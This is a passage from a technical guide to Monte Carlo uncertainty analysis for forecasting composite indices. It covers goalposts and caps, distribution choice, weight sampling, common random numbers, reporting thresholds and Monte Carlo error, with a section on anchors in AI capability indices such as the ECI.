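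A simulated value can also exceed the upper goalpost. The program should then apply the index's rule for such values within each iteration, not to the average at the end. In year 25, with $G$ fixed at 90, A's score has a mean of 88.7 and a standard deviation of 10.9, and it exceeds 100 in about 15% of iterations. Capping the scores at 100 lowers the mean to 87.8 and the 97.5th percentile from 110 to 100. Discarding the iterations that exceed 100 would be a mistake, because they are the ones with the most devices.

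A cut-off also affects the sensitivity analysis. Once A's score is at 100, a higher ceiling no longer changes the index, so the ceiling appears to matter less than it does for the number of devices. The analyst should report how often the program cut a score off. If this happens in a large share of iterations, the goalpost is probably too low for the forecast year.

### Anchors in AI capability indices

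Indices of AI capability use reference values, or anchors, in much the same way as goalposts, and some of these anchors have already moved. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It scales the index so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If $\theta$ is a model's capability on the raw scale of the statistical fit, this amounts to

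$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{\theta - \theta_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}{\theta_{\text{GPT-5}} - \theta_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}$$

This is the min-max formula with 130 and 150 in place of 0 and 100. Scores can fall below 130 or rise above 150, and there is no maximum score.

The capabilities of the two anchors are estimates, so errors in them affect every other score. Suppose GPT-5 is more capable than estimated, so that the true distance between the anchors is 5% larger. A model that scored 140 should then score 139.5, and one that scored 170 should score 168.1. The error grows with distance from the anchors, which is a problem for forecasts because new models are moving further away from them. In a Monte Carlo analysis, the program has to rescale the scores in every iteration, so the two anchors always score exactly 130 and 150.

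Epoch AI fits all models jointly, so new data can slightly change a model's score even if its own results haven't changed. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors, though the rough plan in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* was to keep them as new benchmarks come in. Fixed anchors alone don't guarantee comparable scores. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the same two anchors but produces different scores, partly because it uses more benchmarks, leaves out eight that are easy for humans, and treats each thinking-effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker.

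The ratio between two score gaps doesn't depend on the choice of anchors. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median academic paper evaluating AI models tested models 10.45 ECI points behind the best one available at the time. It compares this with the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.9. Other anchors would rescale both gaps by the same factor, so their ratio would still be 1.3.

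*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes the AAI-Index, a measure of AI systems' autonomy that is closer to an ordinary composite index. The index has ten components, such as planning and memory, each with a lower and an upper anchor. The lower anchor is a strong but feasible baseline, such as a well-tuned single AI agent, and the upper anchor is a target, such as the performance of a team of experts. Scores below the lower anchor become 0, scores above the upper anchor become 1, and the index is the weighted geometric average of the component scores. One component at or below its lower anchor therefore reduces the whole index to zero, unless the formula contains a safeguard.

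Chojecki calculates intervals by resampling tasks and random seeds. These intervals cover uncertainty in a system's results, but they cover uncertainty in the anchors only if the analyst varies those too. A team of experts will not perform identically twice, so the upper anchor needs a distribution. Each draw from it has to be applied to all systems in a comparison. The lower anchor is likely to become outdated as AI improves. If a system's raw result is 0.7 and the anchors are 0.4 and 0.9, its score is 0.6. Raising the lower anchor to 0.5 reduces the score to 0.5, although the system hasn't changed.

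Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has already re-based its composite index of AI models, meaning that it changed the index's scale. The index has had three named versions since 2024, and Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found at least five more re-basings under an unchanged name. They compared the same models' scores before and after each one. The median ratio of new to old scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. At a ratio of 0.56, a score of 50 would drop to 28.

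Someone who fits a curve to the published scores without noticing the re-basings will mistake changes of scale for changes in capability. If the best model improves by 50% and a re-basing then multiplies scores by 0.56, the index appears to fall by 16%. The five re-basings came between September 2025 and October 2026. Five more with ratios in the same range would leave an unchanged model with between 6% and 53% of its present score, so forecasting the published score two years ahead would mostly mean forecasting the company's revisions.

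Zhang and colleagues repaired the series in two ways. The first, chain-linking, uses the models that appear both before and after a re-basing to estimate how much the scale changed, then removes that change. It assumes that the re-basing multiplied all scores by about the same factor, which may be wrong if the new benchmarks are much harder for weak models than for strong ones. The second estimates each model's capability from the individual benchmark results, on a new scale where the May 2024 release of GPT-4o is always zero. The two methods ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). A forecaster should use one of these fixed scales and state which one.

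### The shape of the distribution

To draw a goalpost at random, the analyst has to choose a distribution for it. In the example, $G$ lies between 80 and 100. If all values in this range are equally likely, the distribution is uniform, with a variance of $(100-80)^2/12 = 33.3$. If the probability density peaks at 90 and falls linearly to zero at both ends, the distribution is symmetric triangular, with a variance of $(100-80)^2/24 = 16.7$.

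In a log-uniform distribution, the logarithm of the quantity is uniform, so equal ratios are equally likely. The log-normal distribution, which also suits growth rates, has no upper limit. This is how these choices affect the index in year 15, with correlated draws for the curve and a uniform weight:

| Distribution of $G$ | Standard deviation of $G$ | Share of the index variance due to $G$ |
|---|---|---|
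| Uniform, 80 to 100 | 5.8 | 25% |
| Log-uniform, 80 to 100 | 5.8 | 25% |
| Log-normal, 95% of its probability between 80 and 100 | 5.1 | 21% |
| Symmetric triangular, 80 to 100 | 4.1 | 14% |

Changing the distribution from uniform to triangular over the same range nearly halves $G$'s share of the variance, but only reduces the standard deviation of the index from 5.0 to 4.7. The shape therefore affects the choice of which input to investigate more than it affects the width of the interval. Anyone who attributes a quarter of the variance to a goalpost should also report the assumed distribution.

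Using a log-uniform distribution instead of a uniform one makes little difference here because 100 is only 1.25 times 80. The choice matters when a range covers several orders of magnitude. If a quantity lies between 10 and 1,000, a uniform distribution gives it a 9% chance of being below 100, and a log-uniform distribution gives it a 50% chance. When the analyst knows only the order of magnitude, the log-uniform distribution is usually more sensible. The log-normal distribution suits a positive quantity that somebody has estimated to within a certain percentage.

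The principle of maximum entropy is an attempt to settle the shape by a rule. The entropy of a distribution with density $g$ is

$$S = -\int g(x) \ln g(x)\, dx$$

and is higher the more evenly the distribution spreads its probability. The analyst writes down what is known about the quantity and then picks the distribution with the highest entropy that agrees with it. The idea is to add no information beyond what is known. For a range of 80 to 100, the uniform distribution has an entropy of 3.00 and the triangular one 2.80. An analyst who knows only the limits should therefore use the uniform distribution.

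JCGM has a table that matches distributions to the available information. These are the entries most useful for goalposts:

| What the analyst knows | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Lower and upper limits | uniform |
| Lower and upper limits that are themselves inexact | nearly uniform, with sloping sides |
| Best estimate and standard deviation | normal |
| Best estimate of a quantity that can't be negative | exponential |
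| The quantity is the sum of two independent uniform quantities with ranges of equal width | symmetric triangular |

Many analysts use a triangular distribution when they have a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The table does not support this practice, because its triangular distribution comes from adding two uniform quantities. A triangular distribution is still reasonable if the analyst has grounds to think the middle is more likely, for example because most committee members have spoken in favour of 90. Without such grounds, it understates the uncertainty about the goalpost.

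Moderate uncertainty about the limits adds little to the variance of $G$. If each limit is uncertain by up to $d$ and the midpoint is fixed, the variance increases by $d^2/9$. With limits of $80 \pm 5$ and $100 \pm 5$, the standard deviation of $G$ rises from 5.8 to 6.0, and $G$'s share of the index variance rises from 25% to 27%.

Maximum entropy has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on the scale. If an analyst knows only that $G$ is between 80 and 100, the rule gives a uniform distribution for $G$, but applying it to the logarithm, which lies between 4.38 and 4.61, gives a log-uniform distribution for $G$. Second, the rule uses only the facts the analyst enters. If these are only that $G$ is positive and that the best estimate is 90, the result is an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 90, which gives an implausible 59% probability that the goalpost is below 80.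 JCGM leaves the final responsibility with the person who builds the model and asks for a record of the reasons.

### Asking experts

If the goalpost is an expert target, the experts are the best source for its distribution. It is better to ask them for percentiles than for a minimum and a maximum, because one expert may take "minimum" to mean the lowest possible value and another the lowest likely value. Suppose an expert names 82 and 98. If these are hard limits, a uniform distribution between them has a standard deviation of 4.6. If they are the 10th and 90th percentiles, a normal distribution fitted to them has a standard deviation of 6.2. $G$ accounts for 18% of the index variance with the uniform distribution and 28% with the normal.

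When several experts supply distributions, the program should pick one expert at random in each iteration and draw from that expert's distribution. Averaging their answers instead removes their disagreement from the analysis. If one expert considers 80 to 90 plausible and another 90 to 100, picking between them at random gives a uniform distribution from 80 to 100. Drawing a value from each and averaging the two gives a triangular distribution from 85 to 95, with a standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 5.8. The triangular distribution also peaks at 90, which is at the edge of both experts' ranges.

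Anyone who asks experts for weights should also tell them the goalposts. Nardo and colleagues point out that weights in an arithmetic average are rates of exchange between components and do not measure importance. With a weight of 0.5, one more device per 100 people adds 0.625 points to the index if $G$ is 80, but 0.5 points if $G$ is 100. An expert who thinks of the weight as a trade-off between devices and B would therefore have to change it whenever the goalpost changes. It is useful to ask the expert how many points on B would make up for ten fewer devices per 100 people.

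### Weights that sum to one

The weights have to sum to one in every iteration, or the scale of the index changes. If both components have a score of 70 and the program draws weights of 0.55 and 0.60, the index is 80.5, higher than either component. In the example, we draw only the weight on A and give B the rest. With $w$ uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, this contributes a standard deviation of 1.1 to the index, because shifting weight between scores of 78.3 and 60 has little effect. If we mistakenly drew both weights independently from the same range and didn't rescale them, they would contribute 5.7, which is more than the standard deviation of the whole index when the weights sum to one.

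With more than two components, the analyst can draw all the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that sum to one. It has an average $m_i$ for each weight and a concentration $c$. The program draws a random number from a gamma distribution with shape parameter $c\,m_i$ for each component and divides each number by their sum. The variance of each weight is

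$$\text{Var}(w_i) = \frac{m_i(1-m_i)}{c+1}$$

A high concentration keeps the weights near their averages. In the example, averages of 0.5 and a concentration of 74 give $w$ a standard deviation of 0.058, the same as the uniform distribution from 0.4 to 0.6. *How liveable are London's 15-minute neighbourhoods?*, a recent paper, uses Dirichlet distributions to test its index.

A common default is the flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes all possible sets of weights equally likely, including very lopsided ones. With ten components, there is a 39% chance that at least one has a weight above 0.3, three times its equal share. In the two-component example, $w$ would have a standard deviation of 0.29 and contribute 5.3 points to the standard deviation of the index, more than all the other inputs together. A $w$ of 0.05 would also be as likely as one of 0.5, although few people who consider a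 weight between 0.4 and 0.6 reasonable would accept 0.05.

The alternative is to start from an agreed set of weights, perturb each one and divide by the sum. In the COINr guide's example, the weights of groups of indicators vary uniformly by up to 25%, while the weights of individual indicators stay fixed. The audit of the Global Innovation Index also draws weights from limited ranges. This method is easy to explain to a committee, but rescaling changes the ranges. If two weights are 0.1 and 0.9 and both vary by up to 25%, the small one runs from 0.063 to 0.156 after rescaling, or from 38% below its original value to 56% above it. The large one runs only from about 6% below to 4% above. The analyst should therefore report the ranges after rescaling.

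Perturbation is the better choice when there is an agreed set of weights and the uncertainty is about moderate changes to it. The Dirichlet distribution is more suitable when there is no agreed set, as long as the concentration excludes weights that nobody would defend. Under a Dirichlet distribution, a higher weight on one component always goes with a lower weight, on average, on each of the others, so it cannot represent the views of a committee that wants to raise health and education together at the expense of income.

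Drawing complete sets of weights from an expert panel preserves the relationships between the weights. Nardo and colleagues had 20 experts weight the components of the technology achievement index by two methods. Whenever an iteration used experts' weights, their program drew one expert and used that person's complete set. This avoids combinations that no expert would have supported. However, the draws can only produce weights that someone on the panel gave, so the result depends on who was on it.

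### Switching between methods at random

Some choices are discrete, such as whether an index uses an arithmetic or a geometric average. To include this choice, the program draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1 in each iteration and uses the arithmetic average if the number is below 0.5 and the geometric average otherwise. With three methods, the limits are 1/3 and 2/3. If one method is more plausible than the others, the analyst can give it a wider part of the range.

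Nardo and colleagues used six such random numbers, though not all in every analysis. These numbers determined how to fill in missing data, how to normalise, which component to leave out, how to aggregate, which weighting method to use, and which expert's weights to use. The index had eight components, and the chance of leaving out any particular one was 1/9, as was the chance of keeping them all. After leaving one out, the program rescaled the experts' weights to sum to one.

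Some combinations of normalisation method and average don't work. For example, z-scores are negative for countries below the mean, and a geometric average needs positive numbers. If the program chooses between min-max normalisation and z-scores, and between arithmetic and geometric averages, excluding this combination leaves three. If those three are equally likely, min-max normalisation and the arithmetic average each have a probability of two thirds, although the analyst may have meant to treat the methods equally. Listing two slightly different versions of a method also doubles its chances relative to the other methods. The COINr guide recommends including only methods that fit the purpose of the index. For example, ranks hide how far ahead an exceptional country is, so they are a bad alternative for an index that should reward exceptional performance.

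In the two-component example, switching between the two averages at random would add less than 1% to the variance. The choice of aggregation method matters much more in the technology achievement index, where Nardo and colleagues switched between arithmetic averaging, geometric averaging and a third method based on pairwise comparisons of countries. The average rank of the Netherlands was 6th under one combination of aggregation and weighting methods and 16th under another. They concluded that there was little hope of a robust index if its builders disagreed on aggregation. When they reran the analysis using only the arithmetic average, the ranking became much more stable, even though the other choices still varied.

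### Can value judgements have probabilities?

Random switching treats a disagreement about values as a lack of knowledge. The ceiling of A has a true value that more data would help to find, but a weight has no true value. If half of a committee favours one weight and half another, a 95% interval that mixes the two does not have a 95% chance of containing the right answer, because there may be no right answer. The average can also be a number that nobody supports. For example, the arithmetic average of 90 and 10 is 50 and the geometric average is 30, but the average of the two results is 40, which neither method gives.

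MacGillivray (2019), writing about risk assessment, argues for describing uncertainty formally and then deciding on the basis of explicit values. Vincke (1999) similarly argues that the scientist's role in decision aid is to show how far a proposed solution holds for different sets of acceptable values. For an index, this suggests keeping value judgements out of the probability distribution and running one simulation for each set of weights.

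One reply is that values can't be separated so neatly. Winsberg (2025), in *Managing Values in Science*, argues that "packaging values for transfer is a practical impossibility", whether scientists hand them to policymakers or receive them from the public. This is a weak argument against running separate simulations for different weights, since a weight is an explicit number that anyone can change. The argument is stronger when applied to the many small decisions about which data to include and how to fill gaps, because no user will review them all.

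A better reply is that the draws can test whether a country's rank holds under the different choices that reasonable builders might make, which is how Nardo and colleagues used them. Draws used this way need not express ignorance about values, and the resulting range is useful as long as nobody reads it as a probability. If the aim is instead to forecast what an institution will publish after revising its method, the weights it will choose are a fact about the future, so a probability distribution for them is as legitimate as one for the number of devices.

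For other purposes the objection is right, and the main interval should come from simulations with fixed values. In the example, weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on A give an index of 67.3, 69.1 and 71.0, with standard deviations of 4.8, 4.9 and 5.2. Drawing $w$ at random gives an index of 69.1 with a standard deviation of 5.0, almost the same as fixing it at 0.5. If one group wanted a weight of 0.2 and another 0.8, their indices would be 63.7 and 74.6. The average would still be about 69.1, but neither group would accept it, and the analyst should report the two results separately.

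## Running the simulation and reading its output

Once every input has a distribution, the simulation itself is short. In the two-component example, the program goes through these steps:

1. Draw $K$, $r$ and $t_0$ together from their joint distribution. Then draw $G$, $w$ and the score of B.
2. Calculate the curve for every forecast year from the same $K$, $r$ and $t_0$.
3. Convert each result to a score with the drawn $G$, and apply the index's rule for scores above 100 if it has one.
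4. Combine the scores of A and B with the drawn $w$.
5. Store the inputs, the scores and the index values as one row of a table.
6. Go back to step 1 until the table has enough rows.

In pseudocode, with $M$ for the number of iterations and $C$ for the covariance matrix of the fit:

```
L = cholesky(C)
for i = 1 to M:
    z = three independent standard normal numbers
    (K, r, t0) = (80, 0.4, 10) + L z
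    G = uniform(80, 100)
    w = uniform(0.4, 0.6)
    B = normal(mean 60, standard deviation 6)
    for t in (15, 20):
        x[t] = K / (1 + exp(-r * (t - t0)))
        A[t] = 100 * x[t] / G
        I[t] = w * A[t] + (1 - w) * B
    store K, r, t0, G, w, B, x, A, I as row i
```

All the random draws come before the loop over years. To keep the example small, B has the same score in both years and there is no cut-off at 100.

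The inputs are worth storing along with the index, because the sensitivity analysis requires them and the analyst can use them to find what produced a strange result. If the index later becomes an input to another calculation, JCGM recommends drawing at random from the stored values, which preserves the shape of their distribution.

For some indices, a program has to simulate all the indicators before it can normalise any of them. *Measuring progress from 1990 to 2017 and projecting attainment to 2030* (Lozano, Fullman and colleagues, 2018) forecasts an index of 40 health indicators for 195 countries with 1,000 draws. Its goalposts are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the draws for 1990 to 2030, so normalising the indicators takes a second pass after the simulation. A revised forecast for 2030 can therefore change a country's score for 1990.

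The program should always calculate the index from the simulated components. Assefa, Gelaw and colleagues (2025), in *Trend analysis and modelling of universal health coverage, Ethiopia*, apparently fitted a separate trend to the composite index instead. They forecast 64.7 for 2030, with a 95% interval of 52.6 to 75.2. Their forecasts for the four subindices are 68.4, 66.1, 58.5 and 28.0, which average only 55.3. Even the upper limits of the four subindex intervals average 63.6, below the central forecast for the composite. If the index is an equally weighted average, these forecasts can't all be right, though each trend may look reasonable by itself.

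### One draw for all years and countries

The variance of a difference between two quantities $X$ and $Y$ is

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

If the program draws new inputs for each year, the covariance is zero and the last term disappears. With the central values, the example's index rises by 4.5 points between years 15 and 20, from 69.1 to 73.6. The linear approximation gives this rise a standard deviation of 2.7 points when both years share one draw, and 8.3 points when each year has its own. With separate draws, the index would fall in more than a quarter of the iterations, even though it can't fall in this example, because a logistic curve with a positive growth rate only goes up and nothing else changes.

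To get an interval for the change, the analyst subtracts the earlier index value from the later one in each row and takes percentiles of the differences. Comparing the two years' intervals instead would be misleading, because they mostly overlap (about 59 to 79 and about 61 to 87) even though the index rises in every iteration.

When comparing two countries, the analyst should likewise use the same random numbers for both, but only for the inputs they share, such as the goalposts and weights. The analyst should draw their ceilings separately, because using the same random numbers for them would create a false correlation. If a common cause, such as a worldwide recession, affects both countries, the analyst should include it as a separate input.

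Simulation specialists call the reuse of random inputs "common random numbers" and use it mainly to save computing time. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) compared maternal deaths with and without a programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth. Matching the random numbers for each person and event reduced the number of simulations needed 38-fold in one comparison and 3-fold in another. Separate draws would still give the right average difference in that kind of study, but with more noise. Drawing the same ceiling separately in an index forecast gives the wrong distribution for the change, however many iterations are run.

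*Sparse mean localization by information theory* (2017) points out that sharing a weight between countries doesn't always make the difference between their index values more certain. Suppose one country scores 78.3 on A and 60 on B, and another has the reverse. A higher $w$ raises the first country's index and lowers the second's, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2.1 points with a shared weight but only 1.5 with separate weights. The larger figure is correct because the index has only one set of weights.

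Many programs try to share draws across scenarios by starting the random number generator from the same seed (starting value) each time. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that this can fail because the same seed guarantees the same sequence of numbers, but not that each number goes to the same event. If one scenario rejects a negative ceiling and draws again, it uses extra numbers, and every later input gets a different number than it does in the other scenarios. It is safer to generate the whole table of inputs first, then run every scenario on row 1, then on row 2, and so on.

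### Median, interval and probabilities

The analyst sorts the stored index values to read off percentiles. With 10,000 iterations, the median lies between the 5,000th and 5,001st values, and the 95% interval runs from about the 250th to the 9,750th. In the example, the median and mean should both be about 68.6, the standard deviation about 5.1 and the interval about 58.7 to 78.6. JCGM advises giving the standard deviation to one or two significant digits and rounding everything else to the same decimal place. One digit is enough here, which gives an index value of 69 with a 95% interval of 59 to 79.

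The median is about half a point below the 69.1 given by the central values. The two differ because the average result of a curved formula generally isn't the result for average inputs, and a late midpoint lowers the logistic curve more than an early one raises it. The analyst should publish the simulation median and mention the central calculation, or readers who repeat that calculation will think one of the numbers is wrong.

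For lopsided distributions, JCGM also offers the shortest interval that contains 95% of the values. In one of its examples, this interval is 1.69 units long, while the interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles is 1.76 units long. The percentile interval is usually better for an index because it has an equal chance of error on each side and readers can convert its limits to another scale.

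The probability of passing a threshold is the share of iterations that pass it. The example's index exceeds 75 in about 10% of iterations. Lozano and colleagues calculated the chance that a country would meet a health target in the same way, and also checked whether the mean forecast met it. For some indicators, such as suicide mortality, no country's mean forecast met the target, but the probabilities showed that some countries still had a chance of meeting it.

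Readers can also check a published probability against the published interval. Assefa and colleagues give the infectious disease subindex an interval of 48.0 to 80.1 and a 2.8% probability of reaching 80. These agree, since 2.5% of the distribution should lie above 80.1 and slightly more above 80.

### Comparing the simulation with the linear approximation

The linear approximation from the covariance matrix, extended to all six inputs, gives the index a standard deviation of 5.0 and a 95% interval of 59.3 to 79.0. JCGM recommends comparing the ends of this interval with the simulation's. If the analyst reports the standard deviation as a single digit, 5, the ends should agree to within 0.5. The upper ends differ by about 0.4 but the lower ends by about 0.6, so the approximation narrowly fails this test. Both intervals still round to 59 to 79, which is close enough to suggest that the program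 is correct.

A larger gap can come from a mistake in the program, but it can also be legitimate, for several reasons:

- **Curvature.** For the change between years 15 and 20, the straight-line formula gives a mean of 4.5, a standard deviation of 2.7 and therefore a 5% chance of a fall, which is impossible. The simulated changes are all positive, with a long tail of large rises.
- **Cut-offs.** The approximation uses slopes at the central values. If the central score is 88, a cap at 100 has no effect on the slope, so the approximation ignores it.
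- **Skewed inputs.** The approximation uses only the standard deviation of each input, so its interval is symmetric even if the ceiling is log-normal.
- **Geometric averages.** These fall steeply when one score is near zero. With equal weights, scores of 80 and 4 have a geometric average of 17.9. If the low score drops to 1, the average drops to 8.9, but the straight line gives 11.2.

Geometric averages can also make the program fail. If the low score has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, about 9% of normal draws are negative and have no real square root. Lozano and colleagues avoided this by raising all scores below 1 to 1 before averaging. This is sensible, but the choice of 1 affects the result for countries with very low scores, so an analyst who does this should also try another minimum.

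### When will a level be reached?

Forecasters often want a date rather than a value. Suppose the question is when component A will reach 85 devices per 100 people. Solving the logistic formula for time gives

$$t^* = t_0 - \frac{1}{r} \ln\left(\frac{K}{85} - 1\right)$$

If $K$ is below 85, the curve never reaches that level and the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. With a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, this happens in about 69% of iterations. Many programs then return a missing value, and many functions for medians and percentiles can skip missing values, sometimes by default. The output would be a median of year 19 and a 95% interval from year 16 to year 27. These figures describe only the 31% of iterations in which the curve reaches 85, even though they look like an ordinary forecast.

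The remedy is to store "not reached" as a date later than all others and keep it in the sorting. The median is then "not reached", and the 95% interval runs from year 17 to "not reached". A short table of probabilities is more informative:

| By year | Probability that A has reached 85 devices |
|---|---|
| 17 | 5% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 25 | 29% |
| Ever | 31% |

The table of warming thresholds in *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment report, is a good model for reporting when a forecast crosses a threshold. Each entry gives a central estimate and a 5–95% range, and either can include "n.c.", for "not crossed" between 2021 and 2100. For 2°C of warming in the low-emissions scenario SSP1-2.6, the central estimate is "n.c." and the range runs from 2031–2050 to "n.c.". The chapter states the period, which matters because a simulation that stops in 2100 can't distinguish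 a threshold crossed in 2110 from one that is never crossed.

The analyst also has to define "reaching a level". The IPCC dates it to the midpoint of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds the threshold, and expects single years to exceed it earlier. In the example, the dates are when the fitted curve reaches each level. A measured value could pass 85 sooner, or pass it even if the curve's ceiling is 84, because measurements scatter around the curve.

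The 69% is sensitive to the assumed mean of the ceiling. If that mean were 90 instead of 80, only 31% of iterations would never reach 85. Curves fitted to early data tend to have ceilings that are too low, so the true chance of reaching 85 is probably higher than the table shows. An analyst should publish the assumed distribution of the ceiling next to any such date.

### Coding errors and their symptoms

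Most mistakes in these programs produce a plausible-looking distribution and no error message. The following ones have recognisable symptoms in the example:

| Mistake | Symptom |
|---|---|
| The program draws new inputs for each year | The index falls between years 15 and 20 in more than a quarter of iterations |
| It draws the curve's parameters independently | The standard deviation of the index is almost 7 instead of 5 |
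| The analyst enters B's variance as its standard deviation | B has a standard deviation of 36, and the index about 18 |
| It draws $G$ or $w$ again inside the scoring step | The stored inputs don't reproduce the stored index |
| It restarts the random number generator in every iteration | All rows are identical |
| It discards impossible values without a message | The table has fewer than $M$ rows, or the stored inputs have the wrong mean |
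| The analyst averages the components' percentiles | The interval is about 55 to 82 instead of 59 to 79 |

Discarding impossible values changes the distribution the analyst chose. If the ceiling had a standard deviation of 50, dropping the negative draws would raise its mean from 80 to 86. The program should report how many draws it discards. If there are more than a few, the analyst should choose a distribution that excludes impossible values.

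Even if each component already has a published 95% interval, averaging their percentiles gives too wide an interval for the index. The average of the two 97.5th percentiles describes a case in which A and B are both unusually high. Because A and B are independent, this happens much less than 2.5% of the time, and the resulting interval contains more than 99% of the simulated values. Averaging percentiles would be correct only if the two components always rose and fell together.

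Rounding errors can distort the standard deviation of dates. Some programs calculate the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and JCGM warns that this can lose significant digits. The square of 2031 is about 4.1 million. In single precision, a common number format with about seven digits, neighbouring numbers of that size are 0.25 apart, so the calculated value of a variance of 1 could be badly wrong. Subtracting the mean from each value before squaring avoids the problem.

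It is useful to test the program with known inputs before the full run. SimLab, the sensitivity analysis program described in Giglioli and Saltelli's *SimLab 1.1, Software for Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis, tool for sound modelling*, has an option for this. In the example, the central values must give 69.1, and the two draws worked out by hand in the introduction must give 66.3 and 72.8. After the run, the means, standard deviations and correlations of the stored inputs should match those the analyst specified. Giglioli and Saltelli add that the sensitivity analysis is a further test, because a strong effect from an input that should hardly matter can indicate an error in the code or the model.

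## How many iterations give a stable interval

Two runs of the same simulation with different random numbers give slightly different intervals. This Monte Carlo error shrinks as the number of iterations $N$ grows, and an analyst can estimate it from a single run. If the index is roughly normally distributed, the ends of a 95% interval are much less stable than the mean, so a run long enough to give a stable mean may be too short to give a stable interval.

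### Error of a mean, a probability and a percentile

If the simulated index has a standard deviation of $s$, the sum of $N$ independent index values has a variance of $Ns^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ gives the mean and divides the variance by $N^2$. The standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation it would have over many repeated runs, is therefore

$$\text{SE}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

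Halving the error takes four times as many iterations, and one more correct decimal takes a hundred times as many.

A probability, such as the chance that the index exceeds 75, is also a mean. Each iteration counts as 1 if the index exceeds 75 and as 0 otherwise. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{SE}_{\text{probability}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

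For a percentile, we start from the same formula. Let $q$ be the true 97.5th percentile. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the share of values below $q$ will typically miss 97.5% by $\sqrt{0.975 \times 0.025/1000}$, or 0.49 percentage points. To convert this into index points, we divide by the probability density $f(q)$, which is the share of the distribution per index point at $q$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{percentile}} = \frac{1}{f(q)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

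The blog post *Monte Carlo estimate of quantile* gives this relationship and explains that percentiles in the tail are hard to estimate because the density there is small. For a normal distribution, the density at the 97.5th percentile is $0.0584/s$, so the standard error is $2.67\,s/\sqrt{N}$. The ends of a 95% interval therefore need about seven times as many iterations as the mean for the same accuracy. The ends of a 99% interval need more than three times as many as the ends of a 95% interval.

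In the example, $s$ is about 5.0 and the distribution is close to normal, which gives these standard errors:

| Result | 1,000 iterations | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.020 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Either end of the 95% interval | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Probability of exceeding 75, in percentage points | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.095 |

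Allowing two standard errors, it takes about 2,900 iterations to estimate an endpoint of the interval to within 0.5 points, and about 71,000 to estimate it to within 0.1. Either number is trivial to run for the two-component index. The index in the COINr guide took 37 seconds for 100 recalculations. At that speed, 2,900 iterations would take about 18 minutes and 71,000 would take more than 7 hours.

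The rounded figures can change between runs even when $N$ is well chosen. The upper end in the example is about 78.6, which rounds to 79, but a second run of 2,900 iterations could easily give 78.4, which rounds to 78. This difference matters little when the forecast is uncertain by ten points in each direction, so it isn't worth running 71,000 iterations to keep the last digit from changing. Sensitivity indices are a better reason for a long run, since they usually need larger samples than an interval does.

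### When the formulas need care

The density $f(q)$ is unknown in a real analysis, and *Monte Carlo and Quasi-Monte Carlo Density Estimation via Conditioning* (2019) describes estimating it as generally difficult, but a rough value is often good enough. In the example, the 97th and 98th percentiles are about 0.86 points apart and have 1% of the distribution between them, so the density is about $0.01/0.86 = 0.0116$ per point. With 10,000 iterations, only about 100 values lie in that gap, so the density estimate is uncertain by about 10%, which hardly matters for an error estimate.

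The formula fails at a percentile where many iterations share the same value or where almost none fall. If a program caps A's score at 100 and 15% of iterations reach the cap, the 97.5th percentile is exactly 100 in practically every run, so its Monte Carlo error is practically zero. If half of the iterations use one method and half use another, and the two give well-separated results, the median falls in the gap between them and can jump from one group to the other between runs. Reporting the two groups separately is better than running more iterations.

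All three formulas also assume independent iterations, but draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo are correlated with their neighbours. If the correlation between neighbouring draws is 0.9 and decreases geometrically with distance, 10,000 draws estimate a mean only about as precisely as 526 independent draws. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) derives the corresponding formula for percentiles, which again has the density in the denominator.

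A bootstrap can cause a similar problem. Suppose an analyst stores 1,000 refitted sets of $K$, $r$ and $t_0$ and reuses them in 100,000 iterations of the index. The curve contributes a standard deviation of about 3.0 to the index, so the mean has a standard error of at least $3.0/\sqrt{1000} = 0.09$. The formula with $N = 100{,}000$ would give 0.016.

### Repeated batches

The simplest check is to run the program several times with different seeds and compare the results. *Advancing the Economic and Environmental Sustainability of Rare Earth Element Recovery* (2025) did this for the net present value of a process that extracts rare earths from phosphogypsum, a waste product. With three runs at each size, the median varied by 3.9% at 500 samples, 2.5% at 1,000 and 1.4% at 3,000. In theory, the variation shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, which would take the first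 figure to 2.8% and then 1.6%, close to the observed results. According to the paper, going beyond 500 samples made little difference, especially for the average result, but it used 3,000 because they took only about five minutes. For the ends of an interval, 500 samples would usually be too few. In the example, each end would have a standard error of 0.6 points.

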